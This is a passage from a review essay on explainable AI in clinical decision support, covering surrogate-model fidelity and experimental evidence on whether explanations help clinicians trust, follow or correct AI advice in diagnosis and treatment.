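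The penalty makes the reasons more plausible, but it changes only the explanation, not the dose. If the black box itself breaks one of the rules, for instance by raising the dose when it should lower it, the penalty makes the explanation more likely to hide the error.

The study by He and colleagues comes closer to a direct test than most. In ten cases, clinicians saw the AI's dose with a shuffled explanation and didn't know it was faulty. Shuffling lowers fidelity without changing the dose, but it can also produce reasons that any diabetes doctor would find strange, so it has the same weakness as random words in a tweet. The study mainly compared clinicians working with and without the system. Junior clinicians chose more accurate doses with its help, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, and both groups felt more confident.

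*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a prescribing experiment in which adding a list of important features to the AI's suggestion did not significantly increase how far participants followed it. Several participants commented that the features seemed physiologically implausible. Even if they were right, the model could still have used those features.

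### Could clinicians learn about fidelity through use?

A doctor who uses the same system for months might notice that its tree is unfaithful. The clearest sign would be a contradiction between the tree and the network. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the network flagged 60 patients and the tree classified 25 of them as low risk. If the screen showed both predictions side by side, a doctor who received five of the network's warnings would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one contradiction.

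This works only if the display includes the tree's own prediction, and it doesn't help when the tree and the model agree for different reasons. On the second of the two wards with identical screens, the tree and the model could agree about every patient for months, then start to disagree when the nurses changed how often they wrote notes.

Clinicians would also have to look at the explanations closely enough to notice a problem. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants in an online study spent surprisingly little time on explanations. Kayser and colleagues' participants took 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with a heat map and text. They spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones.

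Patients' outcomes are a poor guide to a tree's fidelity, because a tree can be faithful or unfaithful to the model whether or not the model's warning is correct. Doctors may be slow to learn even whether the advice itself is accurate. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

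The hospital could instead measure fidelity and display it. The doctors on the two wards would then have different information to respond to, but showing people a reliability figure doesn't guarantee that they will use it well.

A doctor who has just received a warning needs to know what share of the network's warnings the tree reproduces. That share is an average over other patients' warnings, so the hospital could also show whether the tree and the network agree about this patient, and how both predictions change when the patient's breathing rate changes.

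## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

The evidence so far suggests that explanations mostly don't help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. In several experiments, clinicians made worse decisions when an AI gave them wrong advice, and adding an explanation did not reliably prevent this. In one large study, wrong advice made primary care physicians' decisions hardly any worse, though explanations were probably not the reason. The explanations in these experiments were heat maps, lists of features, prescribing rules, similar images or written reasons, and none of the experiments used a surrogate tree.

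An experiment can answer this question only if some of the advice is wrong. According to *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made participants more accurate, but all the advice in that study was correct, so explanations that only made people follow advice more often would have had the same effect. An explanation helps people discriminate if they accept more of the right advice but no more of the wrong, or less of the wrong advice but no less of the right.

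Few researchers have measured how explanations affect decisions. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to skin cancer images. Only three of those studies tested the effect on people's performance or confidence. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

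### Clinicians who followed faulty advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

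Two cases came without AI advice, to show how well the clinicians did alone. Six came with a model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age but isn't a sign of pneumonia.

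Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points on their own and by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps therefore recovered about 2 points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even the largest gain in that range would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

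The loss came mainly from diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. The Hospitalist quotes Jabbour as saying that the team had made the heat maps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. These heat maps exposed a serious fault in the model, just as an explanation that points to a metal marker on an X-ray would, but most clinicians seem not to have used that information. The trial was an online survey, and its participants were fairly young (median age 34) and saw only three cases each from biased models, which gave them little chance to learn what the heat maps meant.

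In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) explained the recommendations with lists of features, which are closer to what a surrogate tree shows. They asked 220 clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios, of which five had no advice, eight had a right recommendation and four had a wrong one. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. According to guidelines, the drug is less suitable for such patients.

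Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Clinicians averaged 0.357 when they chose without advice. The table gives the averages when they had a recommendation.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo (only that the advice used diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
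| Prescribing rules from experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Right recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' scores, with or without an explanation. Wrong recommendations lowered scores overall. Among the four kinds of wrong recommendation, only those with the feature list led to scores significantly below the clinicians' unaided average. The feature list may have made the wrong advice more persuasive, but scores with it were not significantly lower than scores with no explanation (0.262 against 0.298). The clinicians were about equally confident in all conditions, so their confidence didn't indicate when they had been misled.

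The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to. The clinicians also scored low without AI, which means they often disagreed with the specialists. Some answers scored as errors may reflect reasonable disagreement about drugs.

### More confidence, but little change in reliance

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Each participant judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages.

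The model worked by comparing parts of the image with parts of images from its training data. The explanation used heat maps to show the four most important matches. These matches were part of the model's own calculation, so the explanation was not a surrogate. On average, the four matches accounted for about 80% of that calculation.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, then to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop was not significant. Confidence rose slightly at the last stage, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, which was also not a significant change.

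Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first says 20 weeks, sees an estimate of 24 and settles on 23 has a weight of advice of 0.75. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, and the difference was again not significant.

They also measured appropriate reliance, which meant moving towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than the clinician's own first estimate, and not moving towards it when it was less accurate. Clinicians did this for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be chance. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so a clinician who always moved towards its estimate would also have scored well. A high score therefore doesn't show that a clinician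 can tell good estimates from bad ones.

The effect of explanations varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Six of the ten became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One person's estimates fell within the model's range for 49% of images before the explanations and 98% after. For another, the share fell from 97% to 69%. One of the four who did worse wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". People who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, but neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit.

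Ten people are too few to rule out moderate effects on trust or reliance. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so the rise in confidence may be due to practice. And sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging it by eye, so the task and the explanations may have been unfamiliar.

A larger study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, had a similar result for accuracy. The 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The further gain from heat maps was not significant.

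### Lay people and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people and doctors in separate experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, later published in *Nature Medicine*. In the first, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI gave its prediction for each photograph and was right for 10 of the 12. Each participant saw the AI's prediction and confidence level, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model.

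The table shows how the AI's advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What they saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge its advice. Written reasons had the largest effect, and when the AI was wrong, they did more harm than a bare prediction, a statistically significant difference.

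Written reasons still gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right, so anyone judging by overall accuracy alone would have recommended them. At the rates in the table, they would beat a bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

After one model had chosen a diagnosis, a separate language model used the photograph to write reasons for it. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the written reasons included "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone without medical training could see that this was true of the mole, but not that it was weak evidence of cancer. When the AI was right, poor written reasons also raised lay people's accuracy more than poor heat maps did.

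In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw 12 cases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. This task was much harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, and its advice raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written reasons, though this difference could be due to chance.

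Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. With written reasons, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, even when the AI was wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help clinicians know when to be unsure.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's view that the groups differ because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports it.

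### Radiologists and three kinds of written advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues varied the format of written advice for 101 US radiologists, who had on average almost 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan.

One group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats. The first was a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second was a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each. The third was a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

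Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's. For the list of five, it counts only the first diagnosis. Each range covers diagnoses with correct and with incorrect explanations.

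| Format | AI's diagnosis was right | Radiologists matched it when right | Radiologists matched it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little reasoning | 75% of cases | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% of cases | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% of cases | 91–94% | 30% |

The step-by-step group accepted wrong advice about as often as the group that saw little reasoning. It did better mainly because it received more correct advice and accepted correct advice slightly more often. The AI was 5 points more accurate for the step-by-step group, which could account for much of that group's 7.2-point advantage.

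Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. This second check left out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference, so the question remains open.

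The correctness of the reasons also seemed to matter less than the correctness of the diagnosis. With step-by-step advice, radiologists matched 91% of right diagnoses when the reasons were correct and 94% when they were not. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the AI's reasons.

Radiologists accepted wrong advice most often when it came as a list of five options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. However, the list was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step advice in only four. The higher acceptance may instead come from the extra cases, if radiologists tend to make the same mistake as the AI in them.

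### Expertise, task or format?

Medical training doesn't generally protect people from wrong advice. Such advice worsened the decisions of Jabbour and colleagues' participants, who treat hospital patients, and of the participants who chose antidepressants, most of whom were psychiatrists. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study are the exception, perhaps mainly because of how hard their task was.

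Suppose 100 physicians see a case in which the AI is wrong. If they do as well as they did overall, about 12 would have found the right diagnosis without the AI. Accuracy can therefore fall by at most about 12 points, which would happen only if all 12 gave up the right answer. The other 88 can copy the AI's mistake without changing the accuracy, because they would have been wrong anyway. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians started from 73%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

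The answer form may also have helped. Physicians could enter three diagnoses, so they could add the AI's suggestion without deleting their own. Many seem to have done this, because AI advice raised the share of cases with the right diagnosis among the three by 43.5 percentage points, about twice the gain for the first diagnosis. On a ward, a clinician who has to accept or override a warning usually can't compromise in this way.

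Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer test of expertise than the comparison with lay people. They called participants deferential if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong, and found more such participants among the students. But people who know too little to get those cases right also meet this definition. If a physician has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly on her own, and the AI is wrong about two or three cases, she has roughly a 70% to 80% chance of counting as deferential even if she never looks at the advice.

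*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found less difference between experts and beginners. Radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but not significantly. The study may have missed a real advantage because it grouped newly qualified radiographers with experienced ones and participants looked at the images on their own devices.

The evidence about format is stronger in one respect, because Xu and colleagues assigned explanations at random within the same task. Written reasons increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice for lay people, but they were the least helpful format on average for physicians, so a result from one group may not apply to the other.

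Among participants with written reasons, the share who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points when physicians saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. Any protection from their training seems to have been weaker when they had not yet formed an opinion.

Expertise probably helps somewhat, but much of the physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice probably came from a task in which that advice could do little measurable harm. A better test would give experts cases they usually get right on their own and count how often they switch to the AI's wrong answer.

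### Can the user check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify that the advice is correct. On this theory, explanations often fail because most of them describe how the model reached its answer, which is often little help in checking the answer itself.

Fok and Weld's main example is a person deciding whether to believe an AI's answer that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, she must solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the path doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision.

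Verification can also be partial. If a drawn path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the person needs to see the paths to all three. She must also know enough to recognise a correct answer.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies and looked for cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let the person verify the AI's advice, and in three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's advice and confidence scores had been enough without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could see the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. Only one of the 29 results concerned a medical decision, the treatment of sepsis.

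In the newer medical experiments that reported how well the AI did alone, it did better than the people it advised, with or without explanations, which fits the theory. Clinicians choosing antidepressants with AI advice scored 0.356, against 0.667 for the simulated system. The sonographers' average error with explanations was 14.3 days, against 9.4 for the model. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. Explanations that let people reliably spot the AI's mistakes should have allowed them to beat it.

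The antidepressant study also provides a small test of whether explanations help more when clinicians can check them against the patient. A clinician can do this with a prescribing rule, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep, but a list of features doesn't show whether those features favour the drug. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians scored higher with rules (0.327) than with features (0.262), but the difference was not significant.

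Other results are harder for the theory to explain. Fok and Weld suggest that an explanation can still help by exposing a fatal flaw, such as when an AI that diagnoses lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps that highlighted bone were very similar to this example, but they had little or no effect. Clinicians who noticed the flaw would still have had to make the diagnosis themselves, but the clinicians in this study could do that fairly well.

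The list of five diagnoses resembles showing the paths to all three exits of the maze, because it also includes reasons for the alternatives. But radiologists who saw the list accepted wrong advice more often than those who saw the other formats. One difference is that a maze has a known number of exits, while the list lacked the right diagnosis in a fifth of the cases.

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study don't fit well either. If they had used explanations to verify the AI's diagnoses, they should have done better with them than with bare predictions, but they did not. Most also lacked the knowledge to diagnose these conditions alone, although recognising a right answer may be easier than producing one.

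People may also fail to check an answer when they can. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors evidence that an AI was wrong. The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an unfamiliar disease. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels were meaningless. The AI gave no explanations.

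In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled high sensitivity and 56% of those labelled low sensitivity. They therefore left about 13 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated, which would mean six or seven fewer recoveries. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group, but the correct rating for both was 50.

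The doctors' choices helped hide the error. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. Anyone who looked only at each group's recovery rate would have thought the labels were right. A doctor could find the mistake only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

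This can't fully explain the second experiment, in which 118 other doctors used a drug that had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so recovery was equally common in both groups whatever the doctors did. The doctors still gave the drug to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was 0.

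Vinas, Blanco and Matute point out that deferring to a system can be sensible when one knows nothing else about a disease, and that the doctors may have assumed somebody had validated the AI. Real patients would also have had histories and test results. But the experiments show that evidence against an AI's advice may not be enough if doctors have to collect and compare it themselves over many patients.

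A deterioration warning is even harder to verify than these labels. Fok and Weld argue that when outcomes are this uncertain, it is unfair to judge each decision by its outcome. Two patients may have identical records and get identical warnings, yet only one deteriorates. If a doctor relies on both warnings, her reliance is appropriate for one patient and not for the other under the usual definition, although she could not tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she relies on the model when it can be expected to do better than she would alone.

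A surrogate tree may let a doctor check the data behind a warning, though it can't verify the warning itself. Suppose the tree gives a breathing rate of 34 as the reason for a high score, but the doctor counts 16 breaths a minute at the bedside. The recorded rate may well be a typing error. This is a reason to discount the warning only if the tree is faithful, and the same was true of the score that extra paperwork seems to have raised. Faithfulness matters a great deal when a person can check only the reasons, though it may be irrelevant when she can check the answer itself, as in the maze.

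## What else changes how far clinicians trust and follow a model?

Researchers have measured clinicians' trust in a model with questionnaires, and their reliance on it by recording what they do with its advice. The two measures often give different results, and much of what affects them is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Three kinds of explanation for one model

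Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians from two US academic health systems to rate explanations of an LSTM that predicted patient deterioration, as eCARTv5 does. For each of five patients, participants saw an attribution list, a rule made with the Anchors method, and a counterfactual, a version of the patient's record altered just enough to bring the predicted risk below a threshold. One counterfactual gave the patient a slower heart rate, slower breathing, less extra oxygen and higher blood pressure.

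After each explanation, participants rated their agreement that it had increased their trust in the model's predictions, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 0.54 for attribution lists, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. All three were reliably above zero, but even the highest was about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". After adjustment for factors such as the order of the explanations, lists scored 0.21 higher than rules, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When participants rated each type again at the end of the survey, lists still came first, but the differences were no longer significant.

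A rule is the closest of the three explanations to a path through a surrogate tree, so this is mild evidence that clinicians would like a tree less than a list. The comparison somewhat favoured the lists, though, because Brown and colleagues added to each list any feature that appeared in the same patient's rule or counterfactual, so the list always covered everything the other two mentioned. Each list had at least five features, while a rule could have as few as two conditions. But 32 of 38 participants said they preferred a rule with only the few most important conditions, so length alone probably doesn't explain why the lists did better.

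All five patients were high-risk. The researchers started from records in the top 5% of predicted risk, altered some measurements to raise the risk further, and had an expert clinician confirm that the patients looked high-risk. Every explanation therefore supported a warning that most clinicians would have found sensible anyway. The study didn't test warnings about patients who looked well, where doctors most need to know whether to believe the model.

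The study also didn't vary fidelity or have participants accept or override a warning. Its closest measure of behaviour was a task in which participants picked and ranked the five features that most suggested the patient was in danger, and could change their ranking after each explanation. An explanation changed the ranks of 0.68 features on average, so it had some effect on how participants thought about the patient, though not necessarily on what they would have done.

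### What people say depends on the question

People asked whether an explanation they just read increased their trust may say yes partly because that seems to be the expected answer. A stricter method is to compare answers to the same trust question with and without an explanation. Studies that did this found no clear increase in trust.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested CORONET, a tool that advises whether to admit a patient who has both cancer and COVID-19. Twenty-three healthcare professionals judged five invented patients with only the tool's score and recommendation. They then judged five more after also seeing a SHAP chart and a plot that placed the patient among past patients with known outcomes. Their ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding didn't change significantly.

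Yet 21 of the 23 had said beforehand that an explanation of each recommendation was important. Twenty-two wanted to know how uncertain the recommendation was, which CORONET doesn't report. With only 23 participants, a moderate change in trust could easily have gone undetected, and everybody saw the cases in the same order. Still, the study suggests that clinicians' demand for explanations isn't good evidence that explanations will change their trust.

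Clinicians also differ a lot in how they rate the same explanation, which average ratings don't show. Bergomi and colleagues had their ten clinicians rate how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them act. No two clinicians reached even moderate agreement in their ratings of any method, including the path through a surrogate tree. The tree paths that the emergency doctors found easier to understand weren't reliably the ones they found more useful.

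### How far an explanation moves an estimate

Nicolson and colleagues measured their sonographers' reliance using weight of advice, |F − I| / |A − I|, where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose a nurse puts a patient's chance of a heart attack at 40%, the advice is 100%, and she revises her estimate to 58%. She has moved 18 of a possible 60 points, so her weight of advice is 0.30.

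Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, used this measure with 20 nurses, five doctors and three other healthcare workers recruited online. Each participant estimated the risk of a heart attack for two patients. For one patient they saw only the AI's prediction, and for the other they also saw an explanation from Doctor XAI, which builds a local surrogate tree. Instead of the tree, the screen showed the patient's past diagnoses as dots, with the ones that had mattered to the prediction in blue. Yellow dots marked diagnoses the patient didn't have but which would have changed the prediction, and a short text summarised the reasons.

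The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A median of 0 means that at least half the participants didn't change their estimates when they saw only a prediction. The explanation, which was derived from a surrogate tree, seems to have changed what participants did, but their stated trust in the system and the change in their confidence were about the same with or without it.

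Many participants didn't like the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found that it made the process longer and harder. People who rated the explanation highly also tended to report more trust in the system, so the poor ratings may be why average trust didn't rise.

The measure makes the result harder to interpret. The AI gave a yes-or-no prediction, which Panigutti and colleagues counted as advice of 100%. A rise of 20 points therefore gives a weight of 1 to someone who started at 80%, but only 0.25 to someone who started at 20%. The formula also ignores direction, so the nurse would again have scored 0.30 if she had dropped from 40% to 22%. Most of the movement was probably towards the advice, but the medians alone are not enough to confirm this. The AI was also right about every patient, so the study can't show whether the explanation would have moved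 people just as strongly towards wrong advice.

The form of an explanation may also affect whether clinicians follow a model. Feature lists had no significant effect on reliance in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, but reasons in clinical language may do better. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians with experience of prescribing blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases before and after seeing an AI's output. A clinical explanation led them to accept the advice more than the result alone or the result with SHAP scores did. Clinicians who accepted more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction. Rewriting a surrogate's output in clinical terms might therefore increase acceptance without changing its fidelity.

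### Following part of the advice

Clinicians can accept some parts of a treatment recommendation and reject others, whereas a warning gives them a fairly simple choice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed this partial acceptance among 24 intensive care clinicians who thought aloud about four real patients with sepsis. A version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model, recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each clinician decided how to treat the first patient without AI, the second with only a recommendation, the third with a SHAP chart, and the fourth with a chart that ranked five possible treatments.

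With the SHAP chart, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale than with the recommendation alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the recommended combination about 42% of the time whether or not they saw the chart, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Each percentage comes from 24 decisions, so the difference is two decisions.

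Clinicians matched the AI's recommendation in roughly 30 of the 72 decisions they made with its help (42%), and even that figure overstates how often the AI changed their minds. For two of the four patients, the AI recommended what most of the senior doctors chose without it. Its advice differed from the senior doctors' usual choice in only six of the matching decisions.

The recordings showed four patterns that the counts missed. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, two accepted some part of every recommendation, and three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or delaying one part of the treatment. One would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if there was no response. These twelve also used the charts more than the others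 did, as evidence for or against particular parts of the advice.

The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each group. To explain the sorting, Sivaraman and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict whether a patient belonged to a given group, then calculated SHAP scores for the trees, which were in effect a surrogate for the sorting step. The SHAP chart could therefore show a clinician which measurements had put a patient in a group, but not why the AI recommended a certain drug for that group. Probably nobody at the bedside would have noticed this limitation.

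Clinicians still read the explanatory chart as a reason for the treatment. One clinician couldn't see why low blood urea would call for fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the AI. The chart didn't explain this, however faithfully the trees had copied the sorting. A clinician can therefore override advice because the explanation doesn't address their question, and a fidelity score wouldn't measure that problem.

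Clinicians also raised several objections unrelated to the charts. One participant compared a recommended fluid dose of 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines and grew sceptical when it didn't. Eleven wanted to gather more information at the bedside, for instance with an ultrasound, which they considered more reliable than anything in the AI's data.

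A later experiment by some of the same researchers shows that the format of the advice also matters. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatment plans. One group saw a single recommended plan, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid.

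| Format | Chose a plan the AI named, without AI | Chose a plan the AI named, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Options to consider | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Options to avoid, when the advice was poor | 15.5% | 4.1% |

In the first two rows, a higher figure with AI means more reliance. In the last row, a lower figure means more reliance, because the physicians were avoiding plans the AI had warned against, including good ones.

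Physicians who saw one recommended plan followed it more often than expected by chance, and about equally often whether it was good or poor. But when it was poor, they were more likely to pick a neighbouring plan, such as the same drug with a little more fluid, which was often better. This group made the best decisions of the three groups, although not significantly better than physicians without AI. Counting only exact matches would have classed these neighbouring choices as rejections. One participant spent more time thinking about the patient because it felt as if someone was watching and judging the decision.

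### Influences that would survive a change of surrogate

Most of the influences that researchers have found on whether clinicians trust and follow a model are unrelated to the surrogate's fidelity. They would stay the same if engineers replaced the tree beside a warning with a less faithful tree that looked just as sensible. The warning would still agree or disagree with the doctor's own impression of the patient, and the doctor would be just as senior and just as answerable for the decision.

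On a working ward, the most important factor is probably whether the model agrees with the clinician's own impression of the patient. Schwartz and colleagues studied the CONCERN system, which marks each patient green, yellow or red, in live use. Clinicians trusted it more when the colour matched their view of the patient, and one nurse said she would trust it less if it marked a patient she was worried about as green. None of the 17 interviewees asked for an accuracy figure until the interviewer raised the subject. They mainly judged accuracy by comparing the colours with their own impressions.

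This is a reasonable way to catch a bad model, but it leads clinicians to trust a model more when its output matches what they already know. A warning about a patient nobody was worried about could help most, but it also lowers their trust. Some nurses had changed how they documented, or said they would, to make the score reflect their own concern. That would build trust by bringing the colours closer to the nurses' impressions, but it wouldn't help CONCERN identify patients the nurses had missed.

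More experienced people mostly follow a model less. In the experiment reported in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), medical students who were more confident, more able or further along in their training followed an AI's advice less. In the Doctor XAI study, participants who were less familiar with estimating heart attack risk shifted their estimates further towards a prediction shown without an explanation. Circumstances matter too. One physician who used CONCERN expected to rely on it more at night, when covering patients they didn't know well.

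Clinicians also care about evidence that a model works. *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, reports a questionnaire of 41 healthcare professionals in which clinical validation and freedom from bias ranked above explainability as reasons to trust an AI. Schwartz and colleagues' interviewees wanted published studies, but one physician said that a colleague's story about a patient caught in time would also carry a lot of weight. Such a story is only weak evidence that the model is accurate, and it doesn't show whether the explanation is right.

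The source of advice seems to affect how far clinicians trust it, even when they know little else about it. Early results in *Why Clinicians Still Trust Humans Over (Gen)AI Systems* (2026) suggest that clinicians find diagnostic advice more credible when it comes from a human expert than from an AI.

Colleagues and patients can also affect whether clinicians follow a model. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, worried that going against a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or have legal consequences. One surgical resident admitted that they might be afraid to contradict the AI even with no idea how accurate it was. Patients can have the opposite effect. A physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) didn't want patients to know about the AI, because it might suggest that "I'm no better than the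 computer I sit in front of".

Some nurses saw the AI as a way to persuade colleagues. One who used CONCERN said she could cite a red score as evidence that a patient needed intervention, and a nurse in the Doctor XAI study thought such a tool could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital when the doctors wanted to discharge them. When an explanation is used this way, neither the nurse nor the colleague can see how faithful it is to the model.

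Fidelity affects trust when a faithful explanation reveals something clinicians find odd. CONCERN, for example, uses how often nurses write notes. One nurse doubted that this could predict anything, because she wrote one note at the end of each shift whether or not something had happened. An unfaithful explanation that mentioned only vital signs might have kept her trust.

### What override records can show

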